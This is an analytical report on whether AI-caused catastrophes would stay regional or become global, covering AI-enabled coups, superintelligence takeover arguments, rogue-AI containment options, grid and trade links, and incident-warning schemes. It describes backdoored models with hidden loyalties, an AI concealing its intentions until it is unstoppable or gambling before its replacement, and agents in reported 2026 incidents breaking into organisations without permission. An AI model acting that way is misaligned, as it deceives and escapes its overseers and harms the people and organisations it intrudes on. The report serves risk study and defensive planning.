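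This argument depends on several assumptions:

- AI can replace people in most of the work that states and companies need, including physical work.
- Delegating decisions to AI brings a large and lasting advantage.
- Countries that hold back can't survive as poorer but independent states.
- Governments fail to agree on common limits.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of this kind treat people as onlookers. In the nineteenth century, English workers broke the machines that threatened their jobs, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects more organised resistance as AI spreads, particularly because many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals. Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union has stronger labour protection and stricter AI laws than the United States,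 and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate. Jedlička therefore thinks countries are more likely to take different paths than to all reach the same outcome.

Resistance may be a weaker barrier than this suggests. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments stop protests before they grow. Resistance in one country also doesn't slow its competitors. Differences between countries are a better reason to doubt that the loss would be uniform, but they could shrink if the advantage from AI were large enough.

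The assumption that cautious countries can't survive seems the weakest, since many poor states have lasted for decades beside much richer ones. Dependence on natural resources doesn't always weaken citizens. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, though it was one before it found the oil. Delegating to AI might also help governments less than they expect. Australia's Robodebt was supposed to save billions of dollars, and a government that watched it fail would have had good reason not to copy it. The danger would be greatest if AI administration worked well for a decade or two and its drawbacks became clear only after officials had lost the skills to replace it.

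### When a small group seizes a state

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and it fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, that AI could remove this obstacle even in established democracies. They identified three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that the state then adopts. A small group could also gain sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

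Past coups have mostly stayed domestic. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. In 2018 Michael Miller and colleagues found little evidence that a coup in one country makes coups elsewhere more likely. But the plotters in those cases used ordinary soldiers and gained no capability that neighbouring countries lacked.

The reach of an AI-enabled coup would depend largely on which country it took place in. A small country that bought its AI abroad would be fairly easy to contain, since its supplier could cut it off and its neighbours could join forces against it. When Iraq occupied Kuwait, a militarily much weaker neighbour, in 1990, an international coalition drove it out within seven months. A group that took over the United States or China would control nuclear weapons, leading AI companies and enormous computing power. Other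 nuclear powers could still deter it from invading them, at least until it found a way to disable their weapons.

Rivals with similar AI could also resist such a group. Epoch AI estimated that open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones in 2025, which suggests that a monopoly would be hard to keep. But the group could stop its own companies from publishing models. It might also have far more computers than its rivals, which would let it run many more copies of an equally good model.

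Hidden loyalties could cross borders most easily, because governments would voluntarily install the models that carried them. If dozens of countries bought the same model for their tax offices and police, it could favour its maker in all of them when triggered. Testing might not reveal this. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that any model on sale contains such a trigger. But it suggests that governments should keep people in the most important jobs, such as commanding police and running elections, even when tests of the software find nothing wrong.

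## Would a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI be global from the start?

A superintelligent AI would far outperform people at almost every kind of thinking, including science, strategy and persuasion. No such system exists, so the evidence consists mostly of arguments and exercises. Some researchers think a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI could never stay regional, because a system able to defeat one government could defeat them all.

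### The argument for a global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the argument for a global catastrophe in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world. If AI improved very quickly, he argued, the first project to reach superintelligence could gain such an advantage before any rival caught up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built anywhere with anything like current methods would kill people everywhere.

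The argument has four premises:

1. The system outperforms all human opposition, including governments that use weaker AI.
2. It can run wherever there is enough computing power, so it isn't tied to the country that built it.
3. It has reason to remove rivals, whatever its final goal is.
4. Distance gives no protection against the methods it would use.

Sienicki and Sienicki object to treating a chain like this as a single claim. They argue that anyone predicting extinction has to explain separately how the harm starts, how it spreads, why nobody stops it and why nobody survives, and that evidence for one step doesn't support the rest. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. But the premises are related. A system that could defeat every army could probably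 also find computers abroad, so someone who accepts that it would win should be more willing to accept that it would spread.

### Does more intelligence mean more power?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against the best program. A human player can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and the same program would probably lose to a decent club player if it began without its queen and both rooks. A new AI would have no army or territory, and it would face eight billion people who have both.

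Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that what a system can do in the world depends on its resources, its authority to act and its links to other systems, as well as on its skill at thinking. But people could supply what it lacks. If banks, power companies and armies already relied on the model when it turned against them, it would have most of these resources, powers and links from the start.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI is unlikely to happen suddenly. AI methods may improve fast, but organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. An AI that behaves dangerously would probably fail in minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one.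 They also doubt that intelligence can improve forecasting or persuasion without limit, since events depend partly on chance. They recommend resilience, meaning many overlapping defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

Slow adoption limits how much power people give an AI, but an AI could still take more without permission. In the July 2026 incidents, agents broke into organisations that had never chosen to use them. Resilience is therefore the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, but it works only if defences improve about as fast as attacks.

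Some researchers think defences could hold even against a superintelligence if they relied on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get round. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* reports that a paper from RAND, an American research institute, is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure this way. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds on the same work. For example, a random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for any computer to try. An attacker would have to use less certain methods, such as persuading someone to hand over the key. This would give defenders more chances to notice an attack, though it would not make a country safe.

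### Where could it run?

The system would need specialised chips, so at first it could run in only a limited number of countries. But North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia all have suitable data centres, and copying the weights between them would take hours. A few copies elsewhere would be enough for the system to survive a shutdown in one country.

The UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests are little help in judging whether a superintelligence could spread, because it would by definition do much better than the models tested. It could therefore probably spread to data centres, but not to phones or office computers unless much smaller models become nearly as capable.

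### Would it want to remove rivals?

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) explains the two ideas behind this premise. According to the "orthogonality thesis", any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have good aims. According to the "instrumental convergence thesis", very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might turn it off and their bodies contain useful atoms. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an AI taking over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving a mathematical conjecture.

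Even an AI whose goal concerned only one city would have a reason to control AI development everywhere. Another country might later build a superintelligence with a different goal, and that system could take the city from the first AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that power can be useful for many goals but deny that every capable AI must seek it. A system with a limited task has little to gain from conquering the world, and one that is unsure of winning might do better by bargaining. The July 2026 incidents partly support both sides. Agents broke into real companies to pursue test scores, the kind of intermediate step that the power-seeking argument predicts, but they cooperated with other agents instead of trying to remove them.

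A single AI system with dangerous goals might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks that people could build useful and safe AI by limiting its ability to pursue goals, but that it isn't clear how to stop others from building the dangerous kind. If each of 50 superintelligent systems had an independent 2% chance of having a reason to seize power, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one did. But the others might help people stop it, so having many systems isn't necessarily more dangerous than having one.

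### How much protection does distance give?

Distance does little to stop cyberattacks or contagious pathogens. Robots and missiles are slower because they have to be built and moved. A remote country would gain time if the AI needed factories, but very little if it needed only computers and a laboratory. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and conditions, so even worldwide disruption would not automatically kill everyone.

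Even if all four premises are true, the catastrophe would not have to be global from the start. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI hides its intentions while it gathers strength and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. There might be no visible harm during the hidden stage, and then harm would appear everywhere at roughly the same time.

An AI might also act before it was ready. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system might take large risks if it expected its developer to replace it soon. A failed attempt could damage one country and warn the others. Such a failure seems the most plausible way for a superintelligence, or something close to one, to cause a regional catastrophe, but such a warning is not guaranteed.

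### Many small harms instead of one event

Kasirzadeh calls the kind of catastrophe Bostrom describes "decisive" because it happens through a sudden, large-scale event. The philosopher Toby Ord has similarly described an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment when humanity fails. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. These harms might include cyberattacks, mass surveillance, false information and loss of trust in governments. Researchers usually separate such "social" risks from existential ones because they are more local and less severe, but Kasirzadeh argues that many of them together could cause an existential catastrophe.

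Suppose the world keeps 100 units of emergency capacity, such as stored food, money and trained staff. Each crisis uses 10 units, and the world can restore up to 15 a year. With one crisis a year, the reserves stay full. With two, they shrink by 5 units a year and run out after 20 years. A crisis that would have caused little trouble in the first year could then be disastrous.

An accumulative catastrophe would start as a series of local harms and become global only if the damage in some places weakened others, or if the same harms happened nearly everywhere. Governments would have years to respond, but there might never be a single event alarming enough to make them act. Kasirzadeh's argument shares a weakness with the argument for a decisive catastrophe: it shows how such a catastrophe could happen, but not how likely it is. Countries also recover at different speeds, which makes a simultaneous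 worldwide collapse less likely. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also be slow, but it wouldn't need a final shock.

### One territory or several blocs

A superintelligent AI might take control of one country and go no further, perhaps because its machines are there, because its neighbours have nuclear weapons, or because its goals don't extend beyond the border. This could be a catastrophe for the people in that country but remain regional. How long it stayed regional would depend on how fast the AI expanded its territory.

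Suppose the system controls 2% of the world's output, about Canada's share, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. If the system's economy doubled every ten years, it would take almost a century to match everyone else's. If it doubled every year, it would take about six years. Other countries could live beside the slowly growing territory much as they live beside a hostile state, but they would have to act within a few years if it grew at the faster rate.

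Several rival AI systems could also exist at once. Bostrom's argument depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time needed to make a small lead unbeatable. A rival three months behind has plenty of time to catch up if that takes 24 months, but none if it takes one month. The small gap between open and closed models suggests that leads are short, though a leader that automated its own research might pull further ahead.

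RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) introduces a report with eight scenarios for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The scenarios differ partly in how centralised AGI development is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promotes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep any one state from gaining an AI monopoly. Under this strategy, a government that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, just as one that launched nuclear weapons would expect retaliation.

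This might prevent a worldwide takeover, but a war between AI blocs could be global too. Sabotage is also easier to deny and harder to measure than a missile launch, so a government might mistake an ordinary technical fault for an attack.

### What loss of control means

Gruetzemacher uses the definition of loss of control from the International AI Safety Report of 2026, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition excludes most incidents in which an AI disobeys, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents acted without permission but the company was able to shut them down itself. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) uses a broader definition that would include those agents, since it requires only that a system operate outside human control in ways its developers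 or users did not intend.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes between cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and cases where it would be "impossible." Governments need an emergency plan for the first kind, but no such plan would help with the second, so they can only take precautions beforehand to make it less likely. Even if control could never be regained, people might survive with no further influence over their future.

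The cause also matters. A loss of control can be "accidental", with no hostile system behind it, or "adversarial", with a system that resists people's attempts to stop it. An accidental one could happen if, for example, trading agents reacted to one another too fast for people to step in.

### What a system out of control would need

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would depend on, and argues that it would need all of them to operate worldwide but only some to survive in one region. He doesn't say which, but we can make a guess from the state of the world's industry.

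| What the system needs | Could one region supply it? |
|---|---|
| Data centres | Yes, in any country that already has them, until the chips wear out |
| Networks | Yes, for contact within the region |
| Autonomous robots | Probably only in small numbers today |
| Factories | Partly, since no country can make the most advanced chips without foreign equipment |
| Power | Yes, from local power stations |

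A system could therefore probably survive for years in one industrial region, but it would struggle to grow there without imports or human help. Surviving takes much less power than growing. A server with eight advanced chips uses about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles, while the largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts. Cutting a region's power would stop the data centres once their backup fuel ran out, but it might not stop every server.

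This matters because Gruetzemacher's aim in an emergency is to contain the system, which means ending its ability to act freely without necessarily destroying it. He ranks the five kinds of infrastructure by how much harm shutting them down would do, from data centres (the least) to power (the most).

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes:

| Class | Measures against a hostile system | Measures after an accident | Cost |
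|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines | Automatic shutdown of one system or site | Limited to about one facility |
| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions and networks | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems | Severe damage to trade and supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Near-certain catastrophe, affecting food, water and medicine for billions |

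"Circuit breakers", which work automatically and are easy to reset, are suited to accidents. Stock exchanges already pause trading after sharp falls, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings become unsafe. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could introduce similar mechanisms for AI now with fairly little political difficulty. Against a hostile system, leaders would have to take deliberate steps of increasing severity and keep each one in place until they were confident the threat was over.

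Gruetzemacher proposes that governments use a class of measures only when the incident is roughly as damaging as the measures would be. Suppose a worldwide Class 2 shutdown would kill 400 million people, or 5% of humanity, and an unchecked AI would kill everyone. If leaders counted only expected deaths and were sure the shutdown would work, they would act once they thought the danger had more than a 5% chance of being real. But if they acted at exactly 5%, 19 of every 20 shutdowns would respond to false alarms. Gruetzemacher instead asks for extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level, but acknowledges that such confidence may be hard to reach quickly.

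Preparation, such as storing food and installing manual water pumps, can make this choice less terrible. If it reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 80 million, the expected-deaths threshold would fall from 5% to 1%. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown, and a hostile AI might be less willing to attempt a takeover. The framework is preliminary, and Gruetzemacher doesn't cover how governments would detect and confirm a loss of control, which may be the hardest part.

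### Three global options

Vermeer studied what the United States could do by itself, at short notice, if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world:

- **Nuclear explosions at high altitude.** Their electromagnetic pulse could damage the electronics and power systems the AI depends on. It is very uncertain how much equipment would fail, the harm to people would be enormous, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.
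- **Shutting down the internet.** This could slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from coordinating. But the internet has many redundant connections across many countries, so a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed, while an incomplete one would still disrupt services that people need.
- **Releasing other AI to fight it.** Specialised programs could hunt the system down or compete with it for computing power. No such tool exists for this purpose, and people might lose control of it too.

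Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing the crisis matters most. The study is exploratory and deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. It therefore gives no reason to think that a system still confined to one region would be impossible to stop. Gruetzemacher draws heavily on Vermeer's work and was one of its peer reviewers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

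### Why stopping it in one country may not be enough

How far a hostile system has spread may matter more than how intelligent it is. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after a very capable system escapes, when it still depends on a few computers that people can identify. One government might be able to end the incident then. Removing many weaker copies from cloud services and household devices in many countries would be much harder.

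Suppose copies of a superintelligent AI are running in 20 countries and each government has a 95% chance of finding every copy on its territory. The chance that all the governments succeed is about 36%, and it falls to about 8% if there are copies in 50 countries. This assumes that the governments succeed or fail independently. A shared detection method could improve the odds, but a flaw in that method could make every search fail.

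Governments that shut down their data centres early would also suffer losses that others avoided. They could lose hospital systems and trade while copies of the AI kept running across the border. They would then have to accept the danger, persuade the neighbouring government to act, or violate its sovereignty. Gruetzemacher doubts that any single nation could manage a widely distributed system without cooperation or such violations.

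Containment could also fail later. If people restored networks before removing the system, it might resume operating. Countries would therefore have to agree on when it was safe to reconnect as well as when to disconnect. Even destroying every copy would not stop another developer from building a similar system.

The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* recounts an exercise in Washington in which players faced an AI that had openly turned against them. They unplugged servers internationally, but this took a few months, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers. The players judged that they had lost. The exercise reflects the assumptions of its designers and players, so it isn't evidence that a real shutdown would fail, but it does show how delay could turn an incident that people might have contained into a global one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues,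 2025) describes four runs of a similar exercise by RAND researchers, in which players acted as senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require leading developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are working on several layers of defence because the strongest systems run across many machines and cannot be shut down at a single point. Neither an American law nor a company's switch would shut down copies on someone else's hardware abroad. For those, Gruetzemacher suggests that governments negotiate procedures in advance for shutting down systems in several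 countries at once.

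## Does cutting links protect a region, and what does it cost?

A region can cut the links through which a disaster would reach it, but doing so usually cuts off help too. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, the lines between France and Spain disconnected in time to protect France, and one of them soon carried power that helped Spain restart. Without any lines, France would have been just as safe, but Spain's blackout would have lasted longer.

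### The best number of links

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this trade-off with a model physicists first used for sandpiles. Each part of a network holds grains of sand, which stand for load, such as the power on a transmission line. New grains fall at random. When a part holds more grains than it has neighbours, it topples and passes one grain to each of them. This makes nearly full neighbours topple too, so a single grain may topple nothing or most of the network.

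The researchers then joined two such networks with a few random links. When they raised the share of parts linked to the other network from 1 in 2,000 to 150 in 2,000, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Beyond a certain point, further links made large cascades more likely again, because cascades could spread more easily between the networks and each new link let the whole system hold more load, so a cascade had more to release.

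The best number of links for one network is not the best for the pair. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2010), an earlier paper on the same model, found that cascades large in both networks happen more often when the networks are linked. A government that cares only about its own grid should therefore build some links to its neighbours, while a planner who mainly fears both grids collapsing should remove them. If AI disasters behaved like this, a moderate number of links would make regional catastrophes rarer and wider ones more common.

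Full isolation has a drawback even when the only goal is to protect the isolated network. It produces the fewest small cascades but more of the very large ones, which Brummitt and colleagues compare to putting out every small forest fire and leaving fuel for a big one. When two networks have unequal capacity, the best number of links between them also differs for each. The network with more capacity inflicts larger cascades on the smaller one, which gives the owners of both a reason to keep adding capacity.

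In the model, electricity passes equally to every neighbour instead of following physical laws, and nobody can disconnect a link during a cascade. The results also apply only to harm that gets weaker when more places share it. A worm or a virus doesn't weaken this way, so an extra link to an infected country gives no protection against the infection and is worth keeping only for the goods, information and aid that also travel along it.

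### Trade as insurance

Trade involves a similar balance. Many economists have thought that it makes a country's income less stable, because the country specialises in a few industries and suffers when they do badly. *Diversification Through Trade* (Caselli, Koren, Lisicky and Tenreyro, 2020) argued that trade also makes income more stable, because a country that buys and sells abroad suffers less when something goes wrong at home.

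Suppose a country's supplies typically vary by 10% from year to year if it buys everything at home. If it buys half at home and a tenth from each of five other countries, and their bad years are unrelated, the typical variation falls to

10% × √(0.5² + 5 × 0.1²) ≈ 5.5%

Specialisation can cancel this gain. If trade leads the country to depend on an industry that adds an unrelated variation of 4%, the total variation is about 6.8%, which is still lower than if the country bought everything at home. If the industry adds 9%, the total is about 10.5%, slightly higher than it would have been without trade.

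Caselli and colleagues fitted a model of world trade to several decades of data and found that trade had made incomes steadier in most countries. But they studied ordinary good and bad years, when a country's partners rarely all have a bad year at the same time. If all six countries in the example had the same bad year, the variation would be 10% again. A fault in an AI system that all six used could cause this, so trade protects a country better against a neighbour's war or a domestic blackout than against a fault it shares with its partners.

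### What an island runs out of first

Islands are the easiest places to cut off. In 2020, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 20 island countries as possible refuges from an extreme pandemic, and ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. In a later study of disasters that dim the sun, such as nuclear winter, they added the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to the most resilient group.

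New Zealand would face other problems before a food shortage. Wilson, Boyd and a colleague estimated in 2023 that the food it normally exports contains 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat. If a severe nuclear winter cut production by 61%, that food would still provide about 1.5 times the energy they need.

Diesel would run out much sooner. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports all its refined fuel. In a 2024 study, Boyd and colleagues estimated that stored diesel would last for weeks in ordinary use and for months under strict rationing. They then calculated how much diesel farmers would need to feed the whole population for a year on a single product:

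| Food | Diesel needed per year |
|---|---|
| Wheat | 5.4 million litres |
| Potatoes | 12.3 million litres |
| Dairy | 38.7 million litres |

New Zealand normally burns around 10 million litres of diesel a day, so a year of wheat farming would use about half a day's worth. Farmers could replace that diesel with fuel made from canola, grown on an area equal to 1% to 7% of the land now under grain. But New Zealand would need refineries for the canola, and its farmers would have to grow far more wheat than they do now. Officials would also have to ration fuel from the start, because if motorists used up the stored fuel in the first month, the country could struggle to harvest and deliver its food despite a huge surplus.

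Other shortages would follow more slowly. Boyd and Wilson warn that New Zealand makes too few of the components its industries need, and that failures in energy or manufacturing could lead to rapid social breakdown even if people had enough to eat. Most countries would be worse off than New Zealand. Japan, also an island country, produces only about 38% of the calories its people consume.

### National or shared AI

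A country that relies on AI from abroad also has to ask what would keep working if it cut the connection. It could rent a foreign model that runs in foreign data centres, run a foreign model on its own computers, or train its own model. The model it chooses determines which faults the country shares with others, and whether the service survives a broken link depends on where the computers are.

| Arrangement | If the link abroad is cut | If the model has a fault |
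|---|---|---|
| Foreign model in foreign data centres | The service stops | All users may fail together, and the supplier can correct the fault for all of them |
| Foreign open model in national data centres | The service continues | Users in many countries share the fault, and each has to install the correction |
| National model in national data centres | The service continues | Other countries are mostly unaffected, but national staff have to find and correct the fault alone |

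A country that trained its own model would probably still share many faults with models used elsewhere. Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, and a national model would probably be trained on much of the same public text. It would probably also be weaker, since few countries can afford the computing power and specialists that the leading developers have.

A national model would also get less testing through use. Suppose a flaw appears once in a million requests. It would appear about ten times on the first day in a shared model that handles 10 million requests a day, but only about once in 20 days in a national model that handles 50,000 a day. The shared model's developer would learn of the problem much sooner and could correct it everywhere. This advantage disappears if the flaw appears only on a certain date or in a rare emergency.

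Rushing out software fixes also carries risks. In November 2026 a global outage affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users, and a separate failure halted air travel across the United States. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that security experts thought the outages were probably linked to companies rushing to patch flaws that AI had helped find. The top American intelligence official blamed maintenance and technical changes, not an attack. If the experts are right, slower updates would have prevented some of the damage but left the flaws open for longer.

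Governments may not be free to choose between national and shared systems. On 20 November, President Trump said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He may not carry this out, but if he did, countries without their own advanced chips would depend more on computers on American soil, and the US government could cut off their access.

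For most countries, the safest affordable arrangement is probably to use a shared model for everyday work and keep a simpler fallback for essential services. The fallback might be a small model on local computers, or staff who still know how to dispatch ambulances and pay pensions by hand, but either would work only with practice.

### Which links people can cut in time

Cutting a link helps only if people notice the danger, decide to act and make the cut before the harm crosses it. The disasters in earlier sections leave very different amounts of time for this.

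| What carries the harm | Time it takes to cross | Can a region cut the link in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines | Seconds | Only with automatic protection |
| Internet traffic (a fast worm) | Seconds to minutes | Only with automatic filters or networks separated beforehand |
| Travellers (an epidemic) | Days to weeks | Sometimes, especially on an island |
| Software already installed | None | No, and a cut may block the correction |
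| Smoke in the stratosphere | Weeks | No |
| Trade in food and fuel | Weeks to months | Yes, but losing the trade is often the harm |

Cutting links is most likely to backfire when the failure is in software that is already installed. A government that closed its networks after a failure like CrowdStrike's would stop its computers from downloading the corrected file.

For the fastest links, a region can either separate permanently or install a switch that disconnects automatically in an emergency. The switch costs less because the region loses the link's value only while it is disconnected. If a link is worth $10 million a day, giving it up costs $3.65 billion a year. A switch that trips by mistake once a month and disconnects the link for two hours each time costs about $10 million a year.

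The switch may also fail when it is needed. If a disaster threatens to cross once in 50 years and the switch fails one time in 20, a disaster gets through about once in 1,000 years. On average costs alone, permanent separation would then be worth its price only if that disaster would do more than about $3.6 trillion in damage. If the switch failed half the time, the figure would drop to about $360 billion. The calculation doesn't include another drawback of permanent separation, which is that the region must deal with its own disasters alone.

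A switch is more likely to fail if something is trying to defeat it. Gruetzemacher notes that an accidental failure stops once the systems driving it are disconnected, while a hostile AI adapts to whatever people do. A switch that runs on the same network as the AI is therefore a poor defence against it. A breaker opened by hand is harder to hack but slower, and failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond, as participants in an American government workshop warned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For this reason, it may be worth permanently giving up the most dangerous connections, such as those that control power stations, even if an automatic switch is enough for the rest.

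Poor information makes cuts larger than they need to be. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in its guidance on AI incidents that people who can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. A country that learned early which software version or group of agents was at fault could disconnect those and keep everything else running.

### Who has to warn whom

The United States and China announced the most prominent warning arrangement for AI on 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same account from the Chinese side. But InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα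 συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and didn't define which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without company reports, officials in one country might know no more about an incident than officials in the other.

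The channel could be most useful for preventing a misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in wasn't deliberate. A call would help only if the other side believed it, and a government that really was attacking would also have reason to claim it was an accident.

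Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

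On 16 October, three American agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the hijacking isn't a control incident even if it causes the same damage.

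The practices create no new legal duty. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to obey existing reporting laws, to share control incidents and near-misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The agencies also recommend notifying affected parties, which could include organisations abroad.

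Voluntary notice can be slow. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI told Australia about a break-in at a government health portal 84 days after it happened. By the executive's count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside organisation. Yet the NIST practices are written mainly for the companies running the tests. Mitiga sells incident-response services, so it benefits from concern about this gap, but the Australian delay is still striking.

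Some older arrangements do impose duties:

| Arrangement | What it requires | Binding? | Who receives the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel, 2026 | Nothing specific yet | No announced duty | The other government |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, 2026 | Sharing control incidents and near-misses | No | American agencies, affected parties and sometimes the public |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, for frontier developers | State or other public authorities |
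| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Prompt notice of accidents that could affect other countries | Yes, for member states | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Notice within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency | Yes, but without penalties | The World Health Organization |

California's SB 53 mostly covers events that kill or injure people, so it would probably not have required a report on the July break-in at Hugging Face. It also doesn't require the state to pass warnings on to other countries. An opinion article in Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, proposes that countries agree on a short common record of each control incident, listing the agent's task and tools, the limit it broke, the evidence, how people contained it and who was affected. Countries could use this record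 without adopting the same AI laws.

Under the health regulations, officials must notify the WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The same criteria would work reasonably well for deciding what counts as an AI incident, with "connections" in place of "travel".

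Cutting links can also hurt the country that gave the warning. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. Foreign customers might likewise disconnect from an AI company that promptly reported a dangerous flaw, but stay with a competitor that said less. The International Health Regulations require governments to justify restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice, but the WHO can't penalise governments that don't.
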